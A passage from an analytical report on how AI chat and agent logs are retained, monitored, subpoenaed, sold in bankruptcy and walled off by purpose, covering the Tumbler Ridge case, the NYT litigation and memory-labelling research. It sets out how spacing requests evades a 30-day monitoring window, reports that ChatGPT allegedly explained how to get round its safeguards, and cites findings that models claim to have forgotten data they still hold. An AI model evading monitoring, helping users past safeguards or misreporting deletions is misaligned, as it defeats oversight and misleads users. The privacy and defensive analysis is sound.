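A provider might also defend retention by citing the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to keep some logs for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems perform in use. The system's provider (Article 19) and its deployer (Article 26) must each keep these logs for at least six months. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, so if the logistics firm built a high-risk system on Claude, the firm could be the provider.

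An agent that books appointments is unlikely to be high-risk. Software that rates employees' performance is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a firm that used it to rate staff from their agent traces would have to log how the rating system worked and keep that log for six months.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and staff evaluation, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

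The Act gives little support to the claim that a model's maker must keep conversations. It requires a record of relevant events, which need not include the full text of every prompt. Each company has to keep only the logs under its own control, so a deployer could meet its duty with records in its own cloud account. Data protection law can also shorten the six-month retention period. The Act shows, however, that European legislators considered a month too short for tracing what went wrong with a high-risk system.

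### Incidents found after 30 days

Anthropic argues that detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time". Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that Anthropic has not explained why that period should be 30 days. Anthropic's September announcement did not give the length of the EFS window either. Whether 30 days is long enough depends on how long an attacker spreads out the activity.

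Suppose monitoring software flags an attack when it detects five related requests within 30 days. An attacker who sends one every eight days never has more than four in the window, and can complete a five-step attack in 32 days without being flagged. Trying 300 variations of a jailbreak at that pace would take about six and a half years. A 30-day window therefore works well against attacks that need many attempts, but poorly against a patient attacker who needs only a few answers.

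Investigators also use logs when they learn of an incident in some other way. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip, rather than from its monitoring, that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and were using models for things outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The 30-day rule did not yet exist and would not have been written for contractors, but if the tip had come two months later, a 30-day log would no longer have covered the misuse.

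Anthropic keeps conversations for longer if its software flags them, but this helps least with incidents discovered months later. Somebody would probably have found a flagged incident at the time, so late discoveries mostly involve conversations the software missed, which Anthropic deletes on schedule.

The published cases do not yet show what the rule adds. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, all of it involving Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule does not cover. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. This may be because Fable has stronger safeguards or because it had been available for less than three of the nine months, but Anthropic may also have missed something. Anthropic evidently caught the reported cases without the new rule, probably in part with data that it keeps for up to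 30 days for ordinary customers. The rule's extra value is in monitoring customers with zero data retention, where an attack with a stolen key would otherwise be hardest to detect. Anthropic has not reported catching such an attack there.

A longer window would help investigators but also give everyone else more time to find new uses for the logs. A compromise is to keep the content briefly and the classifier scores, counts and fingerprints for longer. Investigators who get a late tip could then see which accounts had behaved oddly, though not what anyone had typed. Under EFS, the customer controls the storage, so it could also keep the conversations in its own account for a year. The logistics firm would then hold a year of its employees' requests, including the cardiology booking, and its own managers would decide who may see them.

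## When police, courts and buyers ask for the records

A court can order the provider or the firm, whichever holds the records, to hand over a year of the logistics employees' conversations. A company's promise about how it will use records does not bind detectives, judges or liquidators, whose power to obtain them comes from laws that the company and its users cannot agree to set aside. Singapore's government discovered this when the police used an ordinary criminal procedure power to demand TraceTogether data.

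Companies usually allow for legal demands in their terms. When OpenAI objected to a court order in 2025, the judge replied that the company's terms of service let it keep data to meet legal requirements, according to Dataconomy. A company that obeys a warrant is therefore usually following its own terms, even if its users never expected police to read their chats.

In a bankruptcy, nobody has to demand the records. The people running the insolvent company must raise money for its creditors, and they can sell customer data to do so. If the sale breaks a promise to a user, the user generally has a claim for damages, which ranks with the claims of other unpaid creditors and may be worth almost nothing.

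### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI staff had reviewed her conversations but did not tell the police. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

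OpenAI said after the shooting that the chats had not met its threshold for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Later in February it told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it had relaxed its criteria, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before it would consider a referral. It said that under the new rules it would have reported the account it banned in June. In the spring its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

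OpenAI changed what its monitoring is for by rewriting an internal rule. Many people would welcome this change, and OpenAI announced it, so it is a borderline case of function creep at most. But no legislature debated where the new threshold should be, and OpenAI could move it again.

Victims' families and survivors sued OpenAI in California, where the company is based. According to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), witnesses brought 30 more suits in early September, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for abandoning mediation. On 21 September the province announced its own suit over OpenAI's failure to notify the police. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the government the chats. OpenAI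 has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI was challenging the order as of 27 October, according to the commissioner's list of announcements (OIPC, *Newsroom*). The company has asked the province's Supreme Court for a judicial review, The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

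In the California lawsuits, OpenAI and Altman tried to keep the chat logs under seal. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that they had not given specific, compelling reasons. They had cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for conversations about making explosives and other weapons.

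Her ruling settles who may read the chats. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was negligent, and the most serious claims remain unproven.

| Claim | Who makes it | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account and did not alert the police | OpenAI | Admitted |
| She opened a second account | OpenAI | Admitted |
| Reviewers recommended telling the police and managers refused | British Columbia | Allegation |
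| One phone call could have prevented the shooting | British Columbia | Allegation |
| ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made and suggested improvements | The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources | Press report |
| ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards | Mother Jones | Press report |
| OpenAI had no sufficient reason to keep the logs sealed | Judge Corley | Court finding |

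The claim about the phone call will be hard to prove. After the shooting, the police said they had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. They also said they had seized guns there about two years before the shooting and later returned them to their lawful owner. A call from OpenAI might have led them to look into the family again, or they might have only added it to a file.

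### Should a provider have to report?

The case for a duty to report is that the provider may know something nobody else does. Someone who says nothing to teachers or doctors may describe an attack to a chatbot in detail. If the company's staff have read that and believe it, a phone call is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent.

American law already places a similar duty on therapists. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and then did so. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. But reporting a threat does not help if the people who receive the report cannot tell whether the threat is real. Tarasoff's killer was reported to the campus police by his therapist, and they questioned him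 and let him go.

Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* that Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, doubts that therapists' duty transfers to AI companies. Therapists are licensed, trained to assess threats and held to professional standards, whereas AI companies lack that expertise and accountability. According to Bryan Choi of the University of Colorado Boulder, current law also does not recognise a "special relationship" between a chatbot and its user like the one between therapist and patient. That makes it difficult to hold OpenAI liable for its silence and is an obstacle for British Columbia's suit.

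False alarms are the most obvious practical objection. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks a credible threat can be recognized only from a pattern across several sessions, and Anthropic makes a similar argument about some other kinds of misuse.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the chance that a flagged user is really planning an attack, *s* the chance that a police visit would stop it, *H* the harm of the attack and *C* the harm of visiting an innocent person. Reporting does more good than harm if

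*q* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken visit, and a visit stops one attack in ten. Reporting is then worthwhile once *q* is above about 1%, so the police would be justified in visiting about a hundred people to find one attacker. These figures are invented, and *C*, the harm of a mistaken visit, could be much larger, because a police visit to someone in a mental health crisis can end in death. Sharma also warns that biased monitoring tools may flag members of minority groups more often, which would expose them to more mistaken visits.

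The formula also leaves out people who never get a visit but stop confiding in a chatbot because they fear one. Some of them would have been safer if they had kept talking, because the chatbot would have suggested a crisis line or helped them calm down. Nobody can count these people, so the harm is easy to ignore or exaggerate.

The objection most relevant to function creep is that a duty to report would turn safety monitoring into police work. If a court can hold a company liable for threats it missed, the company will search more widely and keep more data. Jenin Younes, a civil rights lawyer, argues that mandatory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. American law on child sexual abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look. If the government ordered the search, a court could treat the company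 as acting for the government, and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches would apply.

A duty with the same limit seems defensible for threats of violence. It would apply only after a trained person had read the conversation and judged the threat credible, so it would add no surveillance. If British Columbia's account of the reviewers is right, the duty would have covered the Tumbler Ridge case. Supporters of independent oversight bodies want such a body to set the reporting rules and assess threats, which would partly answer Sharma's point about expertise. They also want companies to tell users in advance when their data may go to the police.

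Such a duty has an awkward side effect. A company can avoid it by not reading conversations at all.

### Warrants for chat records

Police can also seek records from the provider. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it described as the first known federal search warrant for a user's data from OpenAI. Investigators of a child abuse website had learned in an undercover chat that a suspect used ChatGPT, and he had shared some of his prompts, which were unrelated to the crime. They asked OpenAI who had typed them. An ordinary warrant seeks the records of a named person, but investigators used this one to try to identify someone from a few odd sentences he had typed.

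OpenAI received only 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and gave data from 132 accounts, according to Forbes. Those figures are two years old, and ChatGPT has since grown to more than a billion weekly users. They also exclude requests to deployers. A detective could seek the cardiology booking from the logistics firm, the clinic or the employee's laptop without adding to OpenAI's count.

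These records have uncertain legal protection in the United States. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops email companies from disclosing the content of their customers' messages. Police normally need a warrant to get that content, and courts have mostly refused to let private litigants subpoena it. The Act allows companies to disclose information voluntarily in an emergency involving a danger of death, the kind of disclosure critics wanted from OpenAI in June 2025.

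OpenAI relied on this Act in the Tumbler Ridge cases, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to seal documents, and a provider could still make a better argument in a later case. If courts did conclude that the Act does not cover a chatbot, it would not stop the provider from volunteering users' chats without an emergency, or police from seeking them with less than a warrant. The Constitution might still require a warrant, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether it protects what people type to a chatbot.

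An agent's traces could be even less clear. When an agent sends an email for its user, the email is plainly a communication between people, but the agent's search of a calendar is much harder to classify.

### The New York Times and ChatGPT's logs

Most people whose chats end up in court have done nothing to attract a lawyer's attention. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and other publishers joined it. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work.

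In May 2025 Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted and to store them separately (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, 2025). The order included chats that users had deleted. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) says that it applied to personal accounts, the Team plan and the API, but not to Enterprise or Edu customers. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve.

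OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep what it had already saved, with no end date, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep saving chats from accounts linked to more than 80 web domains that the publishers listed. A chat that someone in Ohio deleted in June 2025 may therefore outlast the chats she kept. OpenAI stores this data separately, and Lightcap says only a small legal and security team can open it, solely to meet legal obligations.

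The publishers also wanted to read the logs. OpenAI (2025) set out the negotiations in a brief to the court.

| Date | Event | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Publishers propose a sample | More than 1.4 billion |
| July 2025 | Publishers ask the court for a smaller one | 120 million |
| August 2025 | Both sides work from an agreed sample | 20 million |
| November 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to hand over the whole sample | 20 million |
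| 5 January 2026 | Judge Sidney Stein upholds her orders | 20 million |
| 9 March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to hand over a newly found set | 88 million |

OpenAI had offered to search the 20 million conversations and hand over the ones that involved the publishers' work. The publishers and their expert had estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the total, or 200 to 1,200 conversations. Wang held that the rest were relevant too, because they show what people use ChatGPT for, which bears on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

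Stein found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He pointed to the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order that restricts who may see the material. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein found it different because ChatGPT's users "voluntarily submitted their communications", the law firm Jones Walker reports. That reasoning would apply to nearly everything people type into an agent, but it fits less well with the messages an agent finds in a mailbox, because their senders submitted nothing to OpenAI.

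OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* tells users that the company's process for removing identifying details is intended to mask "PII and other private information" (PII means details that identify a person). But OpenAI told the court that the process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone. If the employee had asked about her cardiologist from a personal account, the process would remove her name and insurance number but could leave the suspected diagnosis.

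OpenAI has handed over the 20 million conversations, under controls meant to stop the publishers from copying irrelevant ones. The 88 million conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that the two sides still had to agree on how to hand them over and protect users.

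In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI had told the court that it would have to decompress billions of conversations before it could search the stored logs, so the parties agreed on a sample. If the publishers are right, a narrower search might have been possible from the start, and OpenAI would have handed over far fewer strangers' chats. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

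The dispute over deletion shows a limit of short retention periods. Deleting chats after 30 days protects a company's users, but once the company can expect a lawsuit, deleting relevant chats can count as destroying evidence. Short retention periods therefore have to be in force before then.

### Character.AI's users as an asset

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Its most valuable remaining assets presumably included its user base and what users had written.

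When the online toy retailer Toysmart failed in 2000, it tried to sell its customer list, despite having promised never to share customers' information. The FTC sued, and a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. The case led the US Congress in 2005 to bar bankrupt companies from selling personal information in breach of their privacy policies unless a court appoints an ombudsman to advise it on privacy and then approves the sale.

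The protection depends on the company's privacy policy. If the policy tells users that their data may pass to a buyer, as many do, a sale is consistent with it and the company can avoid the special procedure. The definition of personal information also fits chatbots poorly, since it concentrates on names, addresses and account numbers. A user's confession to an invented character is more sensitive than these, but it may count as personal information only if it would identify the user.

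Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The auction went ahead. In early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, which the court still has to approve. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), sets out what happens to the data:

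- the service will keep running, and user data will move with it;
- the accounts and data of users under 18 will not move.

The best argument for the transfer is that it would keep the service running, so the chats would still serve the purpose for which people wrote them. Users who like the service would probably be angrier about losing their characters than about getting a new owner. But the buyer could later change the terms, and there will be pressure to earn back the $32 million. The main federal protection would then be the FTC's position that companies need consent to apply material changes in their terms to data they already hold.

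The company can exclude minors' data from the sale only if it knows which users are minors, so the chats of a 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth may be transferred with the adults' chats. Data left out of the sale is also not necessarily deleted. The bankrupt company may have to keep some minors' chats as evidence in the lawsuits over the deaths, so the most sensitive records could remain with an organisation that has no business left and little money to protect them.

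The sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe is a precedent. When the company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, British Columbia's privacy commissioner reminded its users of their rights over their information. That June, a court approved its sale for $305 million to a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, who promised to follow the existing privacy policy. Users who heard in time could ask 23andMe to delete their data before the sale.

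### A plan that nobody can read

A provider could store personal chats under encryption keys that only the users have, which would go further than the customer-held logs that Anthropic and OpenAI designed for businesses. The software would still process readable text while answering, so the model could refuse a request, but nobody at the company could open the conversation afterwards. A user might then spend a month planning an attack on a school, describing it as research for a novel, without the model detecting the deception.

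People who want a duty to report would have to accept that the provider has nothing to report, or ask legislators to ban this kind of storage for everyone. They might suggest a compromise in which software reads each chat as it happens and sends an alert without the text. The police would then receive a name, a category such as "violence" and a severity score. Those are weak grounds for a warrant, and many of the people flagged would be novelists.

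People who defend unreadable logs have to accept that some attacks will happen that someone reading the logs might have prevented, and that the victims' families might never learn what the chatbot said. The Tumbler Ridge suits depend on conversations that OpenAI kept, and unreadable logs would protect a company as well as its users. Anyone who favours this design should therefore want another way to check what the model tells people, such as tests by outsiders who pose as users with violent plans.

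The police would have to rely on the suspect's own phone, and on teachers, relatives and neighbours, as they do when people plan attacks without a chatbot. The company would also be unable to show a court that its model had refused.

Which of these losses is worse depends partly on how well someone reading the logs can identify a person who is really planning harm, and OpenAI can now measure this. It could publish how many accounts it has referred to the police since it relaxed its criteria, and how many of those people the police considered dangerous. If the police considered one in three dangerous, unreadable logs would be hard to defend for personal accounts, while a rate of one in 3,000 would make the case for a duty to report much weaker.

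## Keeping an agent's memory separated by purpose

The logistics firm's agent books the employee's appointments and drafts her messages, and it searches one memory store for both tasks. The note about her heart can therefore reach her manager without a warrant, a court order or a sale. The firm could prevent this by keeping what the agent learns in one kind of task out of the others. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, recommended in February 2026 that organisations consider this separation, and researchers published several ways to build it that year.

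### The Spanish guidance

The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is a guide for organisations that process personal data with agents. The agency distinguishes the logs people use to manage an agent from the working memory the agent uses in its tasks. Working memory can hold information that serves the whole organisation, a single activity such as booking appointments, one case within that activity, or one user.

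An organisation can keep all of an agent's memory in a single store and let the agent decide what to use or, at the other extreme, keep a separate store for every activity, case and user. The AEPD leaves the choice to the organisation but lists a lack of separation among the threats. An agent with one store can bring data from one activity into another, or pass it to outside companies involved only in the second. For example, the agency says an agent should not be able to access a user's login details stored for one purpose when a task with a different purpose requires a login.

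The AEPD also wants organisations to store only the minimum the agent needs and to avoid a "default memory" of unnecessary data. In its summary, Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, says that keeping a lot of data "just in case" can conflict with purpose limitation, and that an agent that serves several activities creates a risk of "purpose drift".

The agency's proposed measures for memory include:

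- separating it by activity, case or user;
- setting a different deletion period for each category of data;
- letting users switch off lasting memory, or switching it off by default;
- automatically removing outdated entries and unnecessary login details;
- having shared components, such as the language model, log only where a request came from and what type it was, while each activity keeps its own log of the content.

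Without the last measure, the other separations would achieve little. One model handles the cardiology booking, the shift swaps and everything else, so a full log of its prompts would combine the data that the separate stores keep apart.

### A store for each purpose

The harness normally searches the whole store *M* for entries relevant to the current step. With separate stores, it searches only the one for the current purpose, *p*:

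*mₜ* = Retrieve(*Mₚ*, *oₜ*)

When the employee asks for help with a shift swap, the harness searches the shift-planning store, which does not contain the cardiology note. If the harness logs in to the database with an account that can open only that store, the search cannot return the note, even if the relevance ranking is bad.

Separation makes some tasks clumsier. The firm has to store the employee's working hours twice, and one copy may go out of date. A request such as "book the scan and find someone to cover my shift" needs both stores. The harness could split it into two tasks and pass only the time of the scan from the first to the second.

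Separating memory by purpose also requires deciding which purpose each request serves. The employee decides this herself if she opens one screen for appointments and another for shifts. If she types everything into one chat box, a model has to classify each request, and a wrong classification opens the wrong memory store.

### Checking who will see a memory

A firm can also keep one store and check each entry before it enters the model's context. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, an independent researcher's paper, proposes a check based on who is present:

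1. When the agent saves a memory, the software attaches a list of the people who took part in that conversation, its audience.
2. Before the next call to the model, the software reads from the chat channel's own records who can see the current conversation.
3. It admits a memory only if all of these viewers belong to the memory's audience.
4. If it cannot establish who the viewers are, it admits only public information.

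The third step is a test on two sets, where *V* is the current viewers and Aud(*F*) the audience of the memory *F*:

*V* ⊆ Aud(*F*)

Suppose the employee told the agent about her cardiologist in a private chat. She is the only audience for that note, so the agent does not use it in a group chat where her manager is a viewer. The agent can still use what it learned in the group chat when she talks to it alone.

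Liu ran the software on 79 invented scenarios, some with people prying for information or contradictory records of who was present. All the permitted facts entered the context and no forbidden ones did. As Liu says, this tests whether the software applies the rule correctly. Liu makes no claim about how useful the resulting memory is.

The rule also blocks some harmless facts. If the employee tells her manager and a colleague separately that she will be away on Tuesday, the agent cannot mention it in a chat with all three, because neither memory has all of them in its audience. Liu accepts this because working out what several people already know would require the software to interpret content. For the same reason, only the agent's owner can see summaries that combine memories with different audiences.

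The audience rule would not have stopped the message to the manager. The employee asked for the draft in a private chat where she was the only viewer, so the rule lets the agent use everything she has ever told it. The firm could keep the note out by counting a draft's recipient as a viewer. But then, when she wrote to her landlord, who has never talked to the agent, the agent could use none of its private memories, including the ones about her lease.

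Purpose labels would handle the landlord example better. Each entry would carry a list of permitted uses, and the software would let the agent use the entry only if the current task was on that list. The test is as simple as Liu's, but its inputs are harder to obtain because a person or a model has to specify what each task is for, while software can look up who is in a chat.

### Enforcing a rule in code or asking the model

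A simpler design puts all the memories into the prompt and instructs the model to ignore those that don't belong to the current task. The AEPD notes that this differs from turning off storage. The note about the cardiologist is still in the prompt, and ignoring it depends on the model following the instruction. Stricter instructions helped only a little in the CIMemories tests.

*What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) compares keeping memories out of the prompt with changing how the prompt presents them. (Chang Liu is not the Liu of the audience rule.) In the system it describes, a model first describes each retrieved memory, for example whom it concerns and whether it is still current. Ordinary code then applies fixed rules to these descriptions and drops whatever is ineligible. One version judges whole entries, while the other splits them into parts. For example, the second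 version splits "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" into a preference and a factual claim, so the code can admit one without the other.

Compared with pasting every memory into the prompt, the version that judged whole entries cut failures by 6.7 percentage points on an outside benchmark of 1,200 questions, and the version that split entries cut them by 8.8. The failures included using a preference where it did not apply and letting a memory override better evidence. On a second set of tests, which the researchers had used during development, leaks of memories from one area of life into another fell by 29.5 points with one model and 15 with another, but a third model showed no significant improvement.

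In one configuration, stricter rules on which memories to admit cut this leakage by a further 17.5 points, with the prompt wording unchanged. Presenting the same memories under different headings in the prompt made no reliable difference. When a stored memory contradicted the evidence in front of the model, it misled the model in 91.7% of cases without any controls, in at least 82% under every arrangement that kept the memory in the prompt, and in none when the model had no memory.

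Personalisation got worse, as the assistants failed to use a suitable preference more often, by 7.6 points with whole entries and 5.3 with split ones. Liu and Ding had aimed to cut failures by at least 10 points and lose no more than 3 points of accuracy on any task, and the split version missed both targets.

These results favour keeping memories out over explaining them, though Liu and Ding compared only two ways of presenting them, and a model judged the answers. Their code also relies on a model's descriptions. If the model describes the cardiology note as a scheduling preference, the code will always allow it into a message about shifts.

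A system can reduce this dependence by using facts that the software already knows, such as where an entry came from. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) labels each piece of memory with its owner, scope, origins and authority. The harness checks the labels whenever content enters the context, moves in or out of storage, or drives a tool call. The design defends against web pages that contain hidden instructions for agents. Because the checks don't consider what the content says, they still work when a page has fooled the model. A firm could use the same four checkpoints to enforce purpose limits.

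### Labels that survive a summary

A label on a conversation doesn't restrict how an agent uses an unlabelled summary of it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied this loss as a security problem in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. When an agent summarises a web page into its memory, it can record the page's suggestion as if it were the user's own habit. On one set of office and banking tasks, at least 95.8% of the summaries misrepresented their source in this way. A restriction such as "for medical bookings only" could disappear just as easily when a model shortens the text.

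Xu and colleagues therefore keep the source in a separate database field that the platform fills in and the model cannot write to. A claim in a summary gets no more authority than its least trusted source. The equivalent rule for purposes is that a summary may serve only those uses that all its sources permit. If *U* is the set of permitted uses and the summary *d* draws on the sources *s₁* to *sₙ*:

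*U*(*d*) = *U*(*s₁*) ∩ *U*(*s₂*) ∩ … ∩ *U*(*sₙ*)

Suppose an agent summarises an employee's week from a cardiology booking, labelled only for medical appointments, and a shift swap, labelled only for shift planning. The two records have no permitted use in common, so no task may read the summary, which makes it safe but useless.

Finer labels avoid the problem. The system in *SAFE-Mem* (2026) labels each claim within an entry. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes software that finds which parts of a conversation support each new memory, then gives the memory the least restrictive label those parts justify. The shift swap could then keep its own label even if the agent summarised it together with the booking.

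However, somebody has to judge which source a sentence came from. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) scores how strongly each old entry influenced a new one. A new entry inherits an "untrusted" label only through links that score above a threshold. In the paper's simulation, the scores faded as the agent made summaries of summaries. A threshold of 0.30 was low enough to carry the label through one step, but chains of five steps needed 0.10. A lower threshold catches more real influences but also restricts entries that had little to do with the source.

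### Expiry dates and deletion

Some labels should set an expiry date for the record. The harness can refuse to fetch an entry after that date, and a nightly job can delete it. A summary should take the earliest expiry date among its sources, just as it takes only the uses they share. Otherwise a summary that names the diagnosis could remain for years after the referral letter expires.

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that current models fail to delete information when asked to forget it, even when they say they have done so. Removing the messages that match the user's request is not enough, because later messages depend on them. ChatGPT's users have to delete memories, chats, files and data from connected apps separately, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026).

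Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much survives an ordinary deletion and built a system that removes the rest. When they read the code of mem0, a widely known memory tool, they found that deleting a memory wrote its old text into a history table. Their own system relies on encryption:

1. Each message gets its own key.
2. The software computes the key of each summary from the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote the summary, plus a secret of the summary's own.
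3. To delete a message, the software destroys its ability to compute that message's key. It can then no longer compute the key of any summary that depended on the message.

Copies in backups become unreadable too, so nobody has to find them. To test this, the researchers had small language models write memories of ten long conversations, then deleted messages that contained secrets. They assumed an attacker who had every file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker could recover 70 of 71 secrets from the memories written by the largest model. When every entry had its own independent key, 67 secrets still survived in the summaries. When the keys were linked, the attacker recovered none.

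The cost is that deleting one message also destroys harmless summaries whose author, the model, merely had that message in view. If a user deletes a random share *r* of messages, a memory that depends on *f* messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − *r*)ᶠ

If 1% of messages are deleted, a summary that depends on 130 messages has a 27% chance of surviving, while a note that depends on four has a 96% chance. In measurements, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked on four messages at a time. In this case, the smaller windows improved both privacy and the quality of answers. The system can rewrite lost summaries from the remaining messages, which takes one model call for each affected session.

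Ameur and colleagues describe limits on what any such scheme can erase. If the employee mentioned her cardiologist in two messages and deletes one, the other remains. The scheme also cannot erase what a model learned in training or data that left the system earlier, such as the copy at the clinic's booking vendor.

### The cardiology booking, a month later

With these tools, the logistics firm could store the booking as several entries instead of one note:

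| Entry | Tasks that may use it | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the referral letter | This booking | When the clinic confirms |
| "Sees a cardiologist" | Medical bookings, if she wants the agent to remember it | Six months |
| "Busy Tuesday, 9 to 11" | Any scheduling | Tuesday evening |
| "Prefers mornings" | Any scheduling | When she changes it |

A month later, when the employee asks for a message about swapping shifts, the harness marks the task as shift planning. The model receives her preference for free mornings but nothing about her heart. It writes that she would like her mornings free, which is all the manager needs to arrange the swap. She can add the reason herself if she wants to.

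The arrangement works because the preference and the diagnosis are easy to separate. Suppose she has a procedure and, while booking a check-up, tells the agent that she must not lift more than ten kilos for six weeks. The clinic needs this fact, but so does whoever assigns work in the warehouse. If the label allows the fact to be used only for medical bookings, she could be left on a loading shift, but if it also allows shift planning, her employer would get health information she meant for a doctor.

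Here the agent should ask her. It could propose telling the planner "no heavy lifting until 14 March", without the reason, and the software could add that use to the entry only after she presses a button. Xu and colleagues treat actions such as payments similarly, accepting confirmation only from a recorded event in the user interface and never from the text of a memory. People still have to apply the compatibility test, because the software can only enforce their answer.

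Labels also don't stop people from inferring private facts from permitted ones. If "busy" appears every Tuesday from 9 to 11 for two months, a manager may guess that the employee is having treatment. The firm can limit this by letting the planner check whether she is free at a particular time, without access to the whole calendar.

### An administrator who can relabel everything

All these designs rely on the honesty of whoever runs the system. Liu assumes that the chat channel reports its participants correctly. Xu and colleagues state that the protection breaks if the platform assigns false labels, and Ouyang and Hou assume that nobody has tampered with the host computer. These assumptions are reasonable when the attacker is an outsider, but function creep usually starts with people who have valid passwords. An administrator at the logistics firm could add "staff appraisal" to the permitted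 uses of every entry with one command, and the code would then enforce the new rule as strictly as the old one. Separate stores have the same weakness if one person can open them all.

The firm can make this harder by requiring two people to approve any new use. The AEPD suggests double verification for automated processes that seriously affect people's rights, and relabelling health data for appraisals would deserve at least as much care. Ouyang and Hou's system also signs every entry and records it in a log designed to reveal later alterations. Whoever holds the signing keys can still sign a false label, but cannot change past entries undetected if someone outside the IT department has a copy of the log.

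A log like this would help even if it didn't prevent the change. The telemetry table went from being used for billing to being used for appraisals in small steps that nobody recorded as a change of purpose. In a labelled system, somebody has to add "appraisal" on a particular day, and staff representatives who receive the log can object before the next round of appraisals.

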